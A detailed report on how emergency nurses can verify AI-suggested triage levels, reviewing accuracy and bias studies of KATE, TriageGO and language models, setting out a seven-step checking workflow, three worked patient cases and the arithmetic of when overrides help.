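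Undertriage was three times as common at the worst of the 21 hospitals as at the best, and overtriage was two and a half times as common. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well the nurses in any one department perform. The figures also predate the fifth edition of the handbook.

### Children with behavioral health problems

The choice of standard matters even more for children with behavioral health problems. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues, 2026) covers 74,564 such visits by patients aged 5 to 17 at 15 US departments. Nurses overtriaged 57.1% of the visits, undertriaged 8.5%, and assigned the correct level to about a third.

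Nurses had assigned level 2 to more than four-fifths of the children. The study counted level 2 as correct only if a child had abnormal vital signs, severe pain or reduced consciousness, or was given certain emergency drugs. But the ESI handbook also assigns level 2 to patients who are a danger to themselves or others, which the study's data did not record. A calm 14-year-old with normal vital signs and a plan to kill herself would count as overtriaged, although level 2 is right for her. Nearly a quarter of the visits had suicide or self-injury as the main diagnosis, so the study probably counted many correct levels as errors.

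The study is still useful to someone checking a suggested level. Software trained on the care that patients received can rate suicidal children as low-risk if its data omit danger to self. The nurse should assign a suicidal child level 2 even if the software suggests level 4.

### KATE's test in 2020

Ivanov and colleagues tested KATE against an expert panel. They drew 800 visits at random from the two hospitals that had supplied its training data and hid the nurses' levels. Three clinicians assessed each record independently and settled disagreements by discussion, using the handbook. They dropped 71 records that had too little information or that they could not agree on. The developers kept the remaining 729 out of KATE's training.

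KATE matched the panel's level for 75.9% of these patients, compared with 59.8% for the nurses. The difference was largest at level 2, where mistakes are most dangerous. Of the 145 patients the panel put at level 2, nurses chose a less urgent level for 57.9% and KATE for 20%. KATE overtriaged 6.9% of the true level 3 patients, slightly fewer than the nurses did, so it did not achieve this by rating everyone as more urgent.

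Before the discussions, individual reviewers had chosen the level the panel later settled on for 71.5% to 77.6% of patients, and KATE did about as well as a single reviewer. Trained people reading the same record disagree often enough that no software could match all of them.

Apart from Mednition's funding, several features of the test favored KATE. The clinicians who had corrected KATE's training data also set the correct answers for the test. Dropping the records without enough information removed patients who would be hard for software to triage. The nurses had assigned their levels during real shifts, with patients in front of them and others waiting, while the reviewers judged only what those nurses had written down.

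The test also doesn't show how KATE handles the sickest patients, because only five of the 729 were level 1. KATE identified three of them and the nurses identified none. The study is six years old, so a buyer should ask Mednition for results from the version it sells now.

### Language models compared with nurses and physicians

Most of the recent accuracy studies test language models, and most of those treat the triage level already in the record as correct. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) is the largest, and comes from a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, where emergency physicians do the triage. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues gave seven models the age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs of 39,375 patients. They told the models to apply the ESI but did not include its rules in the prompt.

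DeepSeek v3.1 agreed with the physicians most often, choosing the same level for 59.4% of patients according to the results table (61.7% according to the abstract). Claude Sonnet 4 matched 48.0%, Gemini 2.5 43.6%, and the two versions of GPT-5 about 40%. All seven models tended to choose more urgent levels than the physicians did. Between 2% and 10% of each model's answers were unusable, for instance because the model referred the patient to a clinic that did not exist.

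Nedos and colleagues also report weighted kappa, a measure that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The penalty is the square of the distance between the two levels, so confusing level 2 with level 3 costs 1 point, level 2 with level 4 costs 4, and level 1 with level 5 costs 16. Kappa is then

κ = 1 − (total penalty observed ÷ total penalty expected by chance).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. DeepSeek (0.467) and Gemini (0.465) scored almost the same, even though DeepSeek matched the exact level far more often. A vendor could quote whichever measure looked better, so a buyer should ask for the full table comparing suggested levels with correct ones.

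Small models can do better than large ones if a hospital trains them on its own records. Aljohani and colleagues tested their trained version of Qwen2.5-7B on 353 visits to a children's hospital. It matched the nurse's level in 74% of visits, while GPT-4o, a much larger but older commercial model, matched it in 43%. Much simpler methods trained on the hospital's data matched it in about 70%, so the local examples seem to have mattered more than the size of the model.

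However, the trained model undertriaged 13% of the children, compared with 7% for GPT-4o, whose errors were mostly overtriage. A department that looked only at total errors would choose the trained model without noticing that it undertriaged nearly twice as often.

It is also unclear whether the trained model could usefully score higher, because physicians who reviewed 100 of the same cases agreed with the nurse's level in only 74. The researchers also selected visits with unusually complete notes and left out children with behavioral health problems and most children at level 1, so the model would probably do worse on an ordinary shift.

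Heerschap and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on 10,030 visits to a Boston hospital. It chose a less urgent level than the nurse, nearly always level 2, for 67.1% of the level 1 patients. But the researchers were testing a tool for patients to use at home, so GPT-5.2 received no vital signs or staff observations. The nurses had both, and a model at the triage desk would normally have the vital signs too. All the patients were admitted to the hospital and only 43 had been level 4 or 5, so the study provides almost no evidence about minor problems.

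The table shows how often each of these tools matched its reference standard.

| Tool | Reference standard | Same level | Less urgent | More urgent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KATE (2020) | Expert panel | 75.9% | 9.7% | 14.4% | Ivanov and colleagues |
| Nurses, same patients | Expert panel | 59.8% | 19.8% | 20.4% | Ivanov and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained locally | Nurse's level | 74.2% | 13.4% | 12.5% | Aljohani and colleagues |
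| GPT-4o | Nurse's level | 43.0% | 7.4% | 49.6% | Aljohani and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2, without vital signs | Nurse's level | 57.5% | 13.1% | 29.5% | Heerschap and colleagues |

The first row is directly comparable only with the second, and the third only with the fourth. KATE and the locally trained Qwen model have similar scores, but KATE's score measures agreement with a panel that found many errors by nurses, while Qwen's measures agreement with nurses.

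### When the evidence arrives during a conversation

All these tests gave the software a finished record. A nurse learns the facts gradually, and a tool that listens to the interview would too. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on conversations revealed in stages. Language models had generated 425 of the conversations from real patient records, and clinicians had written another 50. The researchers asked the models for a level after the opening exchange, in which the patient states the main complaint, and again at four later points.

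With the complete record, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a weighted kappa of 0.70 and GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. All six models did worse when given the conversations instead. Removing later parts of the conversation barely changed their accuracy, but removing the opening exchange changed it more. The models had anchored on the main complaint, settling on a level early and giving too little weight to what came afterward.

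When the researchers asked Claude and GPT to list warning signs from later in the conversation, the models found more for the sicker patients, but they did not use this information well when choosing a level. Reasoning at length before answering did not help the larger models.

In a further test on 50 of the generated conversations, the models and three clinicians could decide when they had enough information. The clinicians waited longer, and their kappas were between 0.89 and 0.94, compared with 0.30 for the best model. However, real patients interrupt, forget things and contradict themselves in ways that generated conversations may not capture. The result matters most for a tool that suggests a level during the interview. A tool that reads the finished note is closer to the test with complete records, in which the models did much better.

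Both companies have since released newer models, so the results for these versions do not set a limit on what language models can do. A buyer needs to know which version a product uses and whether anyone has tested that version on triage.

### Which patients are more likely to get the wrong level

Nurses mistriage some groups of patients more often than others. After adjusting for vital signs, illness, hospital and other factors, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients were 18.5% more likely than White patients to be undertriaged and 4.6% more likely to be overtriaged. The risk of undertriage was about 30% higher for people taking insulin or a sulfonylurea and 37% higher for those who had recently been in intensive care. Patients aged 80 and over had a lower risk of undertriage than young adults, but that comparison depends on the study's rules, under which level 3 would be acceptable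 for the 82-year-old man.

Among the children with behavioral health problems, the raw rates of undertriage were almost the same for Hispanic, Black and White patients, between 8.1% and 8.5%. After Hoffmann and colleagues adjusted for the hospital, age, time of arrival and similar factors, the odds of undertriage relative to a correct level were 46% higher for Hispanic children and 28% higher for Black children than for White children. They were also 31% higher for families who preferred Spanish to English. A department that compares only raw rates could miss such differences.

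Researchers can test software for bias more directly by changing one detail and leaving the illness the same. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues did this with ten models and 352 children's visits in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026). They added a single phrase about a detail such as race, insurance, housing or how busy the department was. They told the models to ignore such facts unless they directly changed the clinical urgency.

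Many models changed their answers anyway. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the largest, gave a different level in 41% of the tests, and the standard Qwen2.5-7B did so in 16%. The version of Qwen trained on the hospital's records changed its answer in only 5%. Medical training did not guarantee consistent answers, since one version of MedGemma, a model built for medicine, also changed its answer in 41% of the tests.

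Some of this is instability rather than bias against a group. Adding that a child's language was English changed the standard Qwen model's level for 19% of the children. But adding that the family needed an interpreter made the level more urgent for 17% of the children, compared with 5% when the added phrase was that they spoke English. Adding unstable housing made the level more urgent for 16%, while adding stable housing made it less urgent for 18%. In these examples, the model treated signs of disadvantage as signs of illness, so children from better-off families were more likely to be undertriaged.

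The direction is not always the same. In the UT Southwestern experiment, a stigmatizing detail moved some high-risk patients down the queue. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026), a small study, found that GPT-4o-mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity. White patients in the data were more likely to arrive by ambulance than equally urgent Black patients, so a model could favor them without any mention of race.

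When the added phrase described a busy night or weekend, the locally trained model assigned a less urgent level to 10.5% of the children, compared with 6.5% when it described a weekday daytime arrival. The model may have learned this pattern from nurses who let crowding affect the levels they assigned, although the study did not test this explanation.

### What to look for behind each suggested level

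Level 3 assignments need the closest checking. If nearly all the level 2 patients that KATE missed in its test ended up at level 3, roughly one in ten of its level 3 suggestions was for a patient whom the panel put at level 2. The same calculation gives somewhat less than a quarter for the nurses' level 3 assignments. A nurse who checks a suggested 3 should therefore go back to decision point B and ask whether the patient is high-risk before counting resources.

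Software and nurses may have different weak points. KATE assigned the correct level to 34 of 35 patients with a markedly fast heart rate, and nurses to 13. Among 25 patients with altered consciousness, KATE was right for 21 and nurses for 9. These groups are small, but they suggest that the software is good at detecting abnormal vital signs and somewhat less good at judging mental state. GPT-5.2 also undertriaged 26% of patients with neurological complaints, twice its overall rate. If the vital signs are already in the record, the nurse can do more good by checking whether the patient is confused, weak on one side or harder to wake than by reading the pulse again.

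A suggested level 2 can be too urgent or not urgent enough. Srirag and colleagues found that all six models undertriaged level 1 patients at every point in the conversation, and that the models' suggestions clustered at levels 2 and 3 whatever the true level. So the nurse should first rule out an immediate threat to life, which takes a few seconds at the bedside. Untrained language models more often make the opposite error and suggest too urgent a level. In the hospital test, GPT-4o gave level 1 or 2 to 28% of the children even though nurses had put them at level 3, 4 or 5. If a department accepted all of those suggestions, its level 2 queue would soon be too long to be useful.

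Nurses and software make many errors at levels 4 and 5 that matter little. KATE was right about only half of the patients whom the panel put at level 5, and nurses were right about fewer than a quarter, mostly because it is hard to predict whether someone will need one test or none. It isn't worth delaying the next patient to settle that question. The important check at these levels is for a high-risk patient with a mild-sounding complaint, such as a person with diabetes who "feels a bit shaky".

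The nurse should also recheck any level that stayed the same after new information came in, because the software may not have taken that information into account.

A second language model is a poor check on an AI-suggested triage level, because both models may make the same mistake. The six models that Srirag and colleagues tested agreed with one another more than with the correct level, and a majority vote among them became less accurate as the conversation went on.

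## How to check a suggested level at the triage desk

A nurse checking a suggested level can see the patient, which the software cannot, and can consult the written criteria of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) when the nurse and the software disagree. The seven steps below rely on both the nurse's observations and those criteria. They combine the ESI's rules with evidence on how clinicians respond to software, much of it from outside triage. Nobody has tested the seven steps together.

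1. Look at the patient and answer decision points A and B before reading the suggestion.
2. Work out a provisional level and record it if the display allows.
3. Read the suggestion and check the information behind it.
4. If the two levels differ, find the decision point where they part.
5. Settle the difference by the ESI criterion at that point.
6. Record the final level and a short reason.
7. Reassess the patient if they have to wait or their condition changes.

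### Judging the patient first

Decision point A takes a few seconds. The Emergency Nurses Association considers looking, listening and touching the quickest way to judge whether a patient is stable. The patient's appearance, effort of breathing, pulse, and skin color and temperature may be all the nurse needs. If the patient needs lifesaving treatment, the nurse ignores the suggested level and takes them to a treatment room.

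To assess point B, the nurse asks what changed and when, notes whether the answers make sense, and asks a companion whether the patient is their usual self. Nurses often get this point wrong, as KATE's test showed, which is a good reason to answer it carefully and then read the suggestion with an open mind.

The nurse assigns the provisional level after a history, a brief examination and a full set of vital signs. Unless the patient is close to death, the association advises against assigning any level without these, because doing so may cause significant undertriage. The level is provisional only because the nurse has not yet compared it with the suggestion.

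With KATE, nurses already choose a level before seeing the AI's suggestion. To do the same with TriageGO, the nurse has to choose a level before leaving the data-entry screen. Writing the level down is better than remembering it, because people can revise a remembered level without noticing.

### Own level first, or suggestion first?

The main argument for judging first is that a suggestion influences whoever reads it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the software's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. When the software flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

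The radiologists who saw the software's answers first followed them more closely, whether they were right or wrong. On the findings that experts dispute least, these radiologists were slightly more accurate than the other group when the software was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With so few participants, these gaps are uncertain. Other experiments have found much larger effects. In one that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced mammogram readers from 82% to 46%.

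However, people who have committed to an answer rarely change it. The eight radiologists who answered first revised only 5% of the findings on which they and the software disagreed, although the software was more accurate. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, even correct ones. A nurse who behaves this way will benefit little from the software.

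Deciding before seeing the suggestion may also take longer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the suggestion first. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in speed, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per X-ray.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared physicians who saw an AI system's analysis before answering with physicians who answered first. The 70 physicians diagnosed written cases and proposed next steps, using a system built on GPT-4, an older language model. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85% overall, and those who answered first scored 82% after seeing it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the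 analysis first did 8.9% better, a statistically significant difference.

Physicians who answered first were much more willing to revise than the radiologists had been. After they read the system's analysis, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. This may be because the system was designed to show where the two analyses agreed and differed and to critique each diagnosis, and because the physicians had to either revise their answer or keep it.

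None of these experiments took place at a triage desk, and they do not settle the question. The nurse should still judge first at points A and B, because the answers depend on signs the software may not receive, such as gray skin or a confused reply. The order matters less at point C, because an error in counting resources rarely endangers anyone. Because people are reluctant to revise their judgments, the nurse should have to name the criterion on which the two levels differ, which takes more thought than clicking "keep my level".

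If the software is a language model, it should not be given the nurse's provisional level before it produces its own. Everett and colleagues compared the physician's three diagnoses with the system's in a sample of 58 cases. The system listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had been given the physician's answer, and in 3% when it had not. A model that has been given the nurse's level may repeat it, and the nurse would then mistake the repetition for independent support.

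### Checking what the software received

The nurse should check the inputs even when the two levels agree, because a wrong entry can mislead both the nurse and the software.

**Is this the right patient?** Some systems collect data automatically. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* describes one that nine emergency departments in Shanghai were piloting, which extracts vital signs from the hospital's information system. This prevents typing errors, but a reading from another patient or an earlier visit could enter the calculation without anyone looking at it. The nurse should check that the name and date of birth on the readings match the person at the desk, and that the readings were taken during this visit.

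**Are the vital signs complete and believable?** A surprising suggested level is often the first sign of a typing error. TechTarget reports that nurses at UMass Memorial use KATE's alerts to correct such errors before a physician sees the patient. But a strange number may be real. The Emergency Nurses Association gives the example of an alert older patient who complains only of dizziness but has a heart rate of 32 or 180. That patient is level 1, even if they look well. The nurse should therefore feel the pulse or repeat the reading before deleting a value that seems impossible.

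**Does the main complaint describe the problem?** "Abdominal pain" and "weakness" can describe anything from constipation to a heart attack. Patients with heart problems may report tiredness, nausea or weakness without chest pain, so the association advises paying close attention to women. For abdominal pain, the handbook lists questions that identify high-risk patients, including whether the patient could be pregnant, whether there has been an injury, and whether the pain is constant or was at its worst when it began. Clinicians should record the answers, preferably in a field that the software reads.

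**Is the history current?** An old record may list a cancer treatment that ended years ago or omit a drug the patient started last week. The nurse does not have time to review everything, so it makes sense to confirm the reason the software gives for its suggestion, then ask about drugs that can change what other findings mean, such as beta blockers, steroids, insulin and sulfonylureas.

After correcting an entry, the nurse needs a new suggestion. If the software cannot recalculate, the nurse should ignore the old suggestion and finish triage using the ESI alone.

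### Settling a disagreement

When the two levels differ, the nurse starts with the decision point that separates them.

| Levels in dispute | Decision point | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against any other | A | Whether the patient needs a lifesaving treatment in the next few minutes |
| 2 against 3, 4 or 5 | B | Whether the patient has a specific high-risk feature, new confusion, or severe pain or distress |
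| 2 against 3, 4 or 5, because of a vital sign | D | A repeat reading, interpreted with the patient's drugs and usual values |
| 3, 4 and 5 against one another | C | A list of the types of resource the patient will probably need |

Most disagreements at decision point B arise because the nurse or the software had a fact that the other lacked. The nurse may have seen that the patient was sweating, or the software may have found a kidney transplant in the record. The nurse confirms the fact and applies the criterion to it. If the software never received an important observation, its less urgent level is not evidence against that observation.

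Sometimes nobody can confirm or rule out the fact. The ESI tells nurses to assume that unexplained confusion is new, and it would be sensible to treat other serious possibilities the same way, such as pregnancy in a patient who has severe lower abdominal pain and cannot say whether she is pregnant. This is a judgment, as the handbook does not state it as a general rule.

A suggested level 2 may also come with a reason that is not an ESI criterion, such as "age and arrival by ambulance". The nurse should then check the patient against point B again, and keep the less urgent level if the patient meets none of its criteria. The reason for a level 3, 4 or 5 needs the same scrutiny. For example, "normal vital signs" is a reason to answer no at point D, but it does not rule out a yes at point B.

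At decision point C, the nurse names the resources and counts the types. If a resource is doubtful, the nurse can pick the more likely level and move on. A department that uses TriageGO's scale instead of the ESI needs a different rule for this step, based on the chance of admission.

A bedside test can sometimes settle a dispute over the triage level. The association notes that an electrocardiogram within 10 minutes can help when chest pain is the concern, and an abnormal one makes the patient level 2. A finger-prick blood sugar test can also help when a patient who takes insulin is shaky or drowsy. Neither test should delay treatment for a patient who already meets the criteria for level 1 or 2.

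### Recording the level and looking again

A useful reason fits on one line, for example "Level 2: fever, chemotherapy nine days ago, confirmed by patient" or "Level 3: heart rate 18 was a typing error, now 84." The nurse should record a reason whenever their own level differed from the suggested one, whichever they kept. If nurses explain only their overrides, accepting the suggestion takes less typing than overriding it. When the two levels agree, a reason adds little unless the patient was a close call between levels 2 and 3.

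KATE's maker also uses these notes. Lakes told HIStalk that nurses who decline a suggestion typically document why, and that the company's physicians and nurses review the cases to improve the model. Nurses will write honest reasons only if they do not expect to be punished. UMass Memorial's managers assured nurses and their union that nobody would get into trouble for overriding KATE.

The level reflects the patient's condition at triage. If the patient gets worse in the waiting room, the nurse raises the level and records the change, the reason for it and the action taken. Under the handbook's rules, nobody should lower the level while the patient waits, or change it at all after a physician or other advanced clinician has seen the patient.

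These rules cause a problem when software responds after the nurse has entered a level. If KATE then suggests a less urgent level, accepting it could look like a forbidden downgrade, even though the patient's condition has not changed. The handbook does not address this. A department can avoid the problem by stating in its policy that a level becomes final only after the nurse has responded to the suggestion.

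### Which patients need a deeper check

A full check of every patient catches errors that the nurse and the software share, which a department would miss if it looked closely only at disagreements. But triage takes just a few minutes, and a queue is usually waiting. Nurses who have to complete every step for a sprained finger will soon start clicking through the steps for everyone.

Nurses make many of their dangerous errors at the boundary between levels 2 and 3, which is a reason to concentrate on it. Before Inspira Health, a hospital group, introduced KATE, its nurses undertriaged 51.1% of high-risk patients, compared with 23.2% of all patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI and triage redesign*. Software may also help most at this boundary. At the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar described a study of 227 radiologists in which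 software helped most when the clinician was unsure and the software's confidence was high. Low-confidence suggestions made the radiologists perform worse.

"Check level 3 carefully" is too broad to be a useful rule, since level 3 is the most common level. A workable compromise is a short check for everyone, consisting of points A and B, the patient's identity and the vital signs, and a deeper one for patients at level 3, 4 or 5 who also meet at least one of these conditions:

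- the nurse's level and the suggested level differ
- a vital sign is in the danger zone, or a drug could be hiding an abnormal one
- the patient takes insulin or a sulfonylurea
- the patient has a weakened immune system, or is or recently was pregnant
- the patient is old and has a vague complaint or abdominal pain
- nobody can describe the patient's usual mental state

The age condition is based partly on research that the Emergency Nurses Association cites, in which nurses undertriaged up to 31% of patients with abdominal pain and 52.1% of those over 80. The exact list is debatable, and a department should adjust it to fit the errors it finds in its own records.

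Relying on the suggestion itself to make nurses think harder would be a mistake. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), only seven of the 158 participants who commented on how software had affected their decisions wrote that it had led them to think harder about the patient or re-evaluate the case.

### Does a less urgent suggestion need stronger evidence?

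If the nurse's provisional level is 2 and the software suggests 3, wrongly accepting the suggestion makes a high-risk patient wait. That is usually worse than wrongly rejecting it, which gives a stable patient a bed that someone else may need.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability that the patient is high-risk, and suppose that wrongly assigning level 3 does *k* times as much harm as wrongly assigning level 2. The expected harm is *p* × *k* at level 3 and 1 − *p* at level 2. Level 2 is therefore the better choice whenever

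*p* > 1 ÷ (*k* + 1).

If *k* is 9, a value invented for this example, the nurse should choose level 2 for any patient with more than a 10% chance of being high-risk. Nobody can estimate this chance precisely in a few minutes, but if *k* is large, the nurse should not choose level 3 just because the patient is probably stable.

The ESI's own rules also favor the more urgent level. Unexplained confusion counts as new, vital signs can raise a patient's urgency but not lower it, and a waiting patient's level can only become more urgent. Missing information tends to make patients look less sick than they are, because an unrecorded symptom cannot raise the urgency of the suggested level.

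Overtriage is far more common than undertriage, and nurses would add to it if they accepted every suggestion of a more urgent level. Some of the software's value also comes from its less urgent suggestions. At the three departments that Levin and colleagues studied, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4% after they started using TriageGO, which let more patients use the fast track.

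The stricter standard should therefore apply only when a suggestion would move a patient out of level 1 or 2. Before accepting such a suggestion, the nurse should be able to say what made the patient seem high-risk and why it no longer does, for instance because a repeat reading was normal. If the nurse's only new evidence is the suggestion, the more urgent level should stand. Ordinary evidence is enough to move a patient up or down between levels 3, 4 and 5.

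When the AI suggests a more urgent level than the nurse chose, the nurse does not have to accept it but should always recheck the patient. Shanahan told TechTarget about a nurse at UMass Memorial who disagreed with KATE about how sick a patient was. About 20 minutes later, the patient had a seizure. One incident cannot show that KATE is usually right, and the nurse's level may have been reasonable at the time, but another minute with that patient would still have been worthwhile.

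### When to call a colleague

Alerting others to a level 1 or 2 patient is routine. The harder decision is whether to ask for help in choosing the level.

A colleague can look at the patient, unlike a second language model. But consulting a colleague interrupts their work, and they may be wrong too, since even the experts in KATE's test often disagreed before they conferred. A colleague may also press for a downgrade because the department is full, a practice that the Emergency Nurses Association calls dangerous. Asking a clinical question, such as "Does she seem confused to you?", is safer than asking whether the patient can wait.

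Nurses may not ask for help when they most need it. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who had recorded their own answer first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the software. A department that asks nurses to judge first should therefore set fixed triggers for a call:

- the two levels are still two or more apart after the nurse has checked the inputs
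- the nurse cannot decide between levels 1 and 2, or between 2 and 3, after one more look
- the software does not let the nurse enter the level that the patient needs

While waiting for an answer, the nurse should assume the more urgent level. The last trigger matters at hospitals where TriageGO allows a change of only one level. The patient should go where their condition requires, and staff can correct the record later. A physician who gives advice should let the nurse decide the level.

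### Three patients

The three patients below are hypothetical, although the first is based on an example in the handbook. Each has a heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation within the adult limits, so none triggers a warning at point D.

| | Man, 45, swollen calf | Woman, 78, weakness | Woman, 52, sore throat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats/min) | 88 | 78 | 96 |
| Breathing rate (breaths/min) | 16 | 18 | 18 |
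| Oxygen saturation | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Blood pressure (mm Hg) | 132/80 | 134/76 | 124/76 |
| Temperature | 36.9°C | 36.8°C | 38.4°C |
| Nurse's provisional level | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Suggested level | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Final level | 3 | 2 | 2 |

**The swollen calf.** The man's left lower leg has been painful and swollen for two days, since a 12-hour car trip. The nurse suspects a blood clot. Part of a clot can break off and travel to the lungs, so at point B she asks about chest pain, breathlessness and fainting. He has had none of these, and his foot is warm with normal feeling. He will need blood tests and an ultrasound scan, which count as two resources, so her provisional level is 3. The software also suggests 3, and the name and readings on the screen are his, so the nurse accepts the suggestion.

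A nurse who accepted the suggestion without checking would have assigned the same level, but would not have known whether he was short of breath. Because of the questions, the nurse and the patient also know what to watch for. She asks him to come back to the desk at once if his breathing changes. He returns 40 minutes later because it has, and his heart rate is now 118 and his oxygen saturation 91%. The nurse raises him from level 3, which was correct when she assigned it, to level 2, records why and alerts the charge nurse.

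A neighbor brings in a 78-year-old woman who has felt weak and eaten little for two days. The nurse types that into the note. While taking her blood pressure, he asks what month it is. She gives the wrong month, then loses track of the question. The neighbor barely knows her and cannot say whether this is normal for her. The nurse follows the ESI's rule and assumes the confusion is new, so he provisionally assigns level 2.

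The software suggests level 3 based on normal vital signs and a probable need for blood tests and fluids. Both reasons are true, but the choice between levels 2 and 3 is made at point B and depends on a fact missing from the note. The nurse adds "disoriented, usual state unknown" and keeps level 2 without waiting to see whether the suggestion changes. A finger-prick test shows normal blood sugar, but other causes of the disorientation remain possible, such as low sodium or bleeding in the skull.

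Checking the screen alone would not have caught this error, because the vital signs are accurate, the resource count is right and the explanation fits the note. A nurse who read the suggestion first and found nothing wrong with it would probably have sent her to the waiting room, where staff could easily mistake her quiet confusion for tiredness.

The third patient has had a sore throat and fever since the previous evening. She is alert, swallows normally and says she is otherwise healthy. The nurse expects a throat culture and perhaps a prescription. That counts as one resource, so the provisional level is 4. The software suggests level 2 because her record lists chemotherapy.

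The levels are two apart, and the nurse first thinks the record is out of date. She asks, "Are you having any treatment for cancer?" The woman had an infusion nine days ago but did not mention it because she thought it was unrelated to her throat. Fever in a patient on chemotherapy is a high-risk situation at point B because the treatment weakens the body's defenses, and an infection can quickly become dangerous. The nurse changes the level to 2 and tells the charge nurse why, so that the woman does not wait among other people with infections.

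Dismissing the alert as another false alarm would have left her at level 4. Accepting it without asking would have produced the right level, but only because the record happened to be current. If her last infusion had been three years ago and she had since recovered fully, the answer to the same question would have justified keeping level 4.

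## Which errors verification catches and which it adds

A nurse who checks a suggested level can correct an error, as happened with the disoriented 78-year-old, or introduce one, as would have happened if the nurse had dismissed the alert about the woman on chemotherapy. An override is a rescue if it replaces a wrong suggestion with the correct level, and a wrongful override if it replaces a correct suggestion with a wrong level. Checking makes triage more accurate only if rescues outnumber wrongful overrides. This is harder when most suggestions are correct, as they are here, because nurses have more chances to make a wrongful override than a rescue.

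### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose the software suggests the wrong level for a share *e* of patients. Nurses rescue a share *r* of these errors and wrongly override a share *f* of the correct suggestions. The final level is correct for two groups of patients: those whose correct suggestion the nurse left alone, (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*), and those whose wrong suggestion the nurse rescued, *e* × *r*. Therefore

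final accuracy = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e* × *r*.

If nurses accepted everything, accuracy would be 1 − *e*. Subtracting this from the formula leaves *e* × *r* − (1 − *e*) × *f*, which is positive only if

*r* ÷ *f* > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*.

In its 2020 test, KATE's triage levels differed from the expert panel's for 24.1% of patients, so *e* is 0.241 and the right-hand side is 0.759 ÷ 0.241, or about 3.15. Because KATE made about three correct suggestions for every wrong one, verification reduces errors overall only if the rescue rate is more than about 3.15 times the rate of wrongful overrides.

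Two hypothetical departments each see 1,000 patients, with 759 correct suggestions and 241 wrong ones. In both, nurses wrongly override 10% of the correct suggestions, or about 76. Nurses in the first department correct 40% of the wrong suggestions, or about 96, and accuracy rises from 75.9% to 78.0%. Nurses in the second correct only 20%, or about 48, and accuracy falls to 73.1%, so that department would be more accurate if its nurses accepted every suggestion. Both results are still well above the 59.8% that nurses achieved without KATE in the same test, so the software can improve a department's accuracy even when checking its suggestions reduces the gain slightly.

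The requirement gets stricter as the software becomes more accurate. If the software were right 90% of the time, *r* would have to exceed nine times *f*, so nurses who wrongly overrode 10% of correct suggestions would need to catch 90% of the errors to break even. At 95% accuracy, *r* would have to exceed 19 times *f*. Frequent overrides of accurate software will usually make the results worse, unless nurses override only when they have information about the patient that the software lacks.

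The formula simplifies in two ways. It doesn't count a rescue when a nurse replaces one wrong level with another, even if the change helps the patient. For example, a nurse might raise a true level 2 patient from a suggested 4 to a 3. The formula also uses averages for *r* and *f*, although some nurses may accept nearly every suggestion and others may override often.

### Why average accuracy hides a missed level 2

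The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. In KATE's test, 9.7% of its levels were not urgent enough and 14.4% were too urgent, the equivalent of 97 and 144 patients in 1,000. Suppose two groups of nurses check these suggestions, and each group makes 96 rescues and 76 wrongful overrides. The first group only lowers the urgency. The second group rescues 80 undertriaged and 16 overtriaged patients, and all its wrongful overrides raise the urgency.

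| Per 1,000 patients | Undertriaged | Overtriaged | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 97 | 144 | 759 |
| Nurses who only lower the urgency | 173 | 48 | 779 |
| Nurses who mostly raise it | 17 | 204 | 779 |

Both groups reach about 78%, so a manager who saw only that figure could not tell them apart, but the first undertriages ten times as many patients as the second. These are extreme cases, and the second group's 204 overtriaged patients would slow the queue for everyone.

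The solution is to count errors separately for patients whose correct level is 2. KATE chose a less urgent level for 20% of them, so it would miss 200 of every 1,000. If nurses corrected half of these misses but also wrongly lowered 5% of the 800 patients KATE had placed correctly, 100 misses would remain and 40 would be added. The total would be 140, which is fewer than 200 but more than the 100 that the correction rate alone suggests. A department needs both rates for this group because wrongly lowering a correct level 2 does the same harm as failing to correct a miss.

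### Experiments with wrong advice

The rescue rate depends on whether people notice that the software is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it, lowers that rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it: people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. At triage, a nurse using KATE may take the absence of an alert as proof that a level 3 is safe, and a nurse using TriageGO may accept a wrong level because it is already on the screen.

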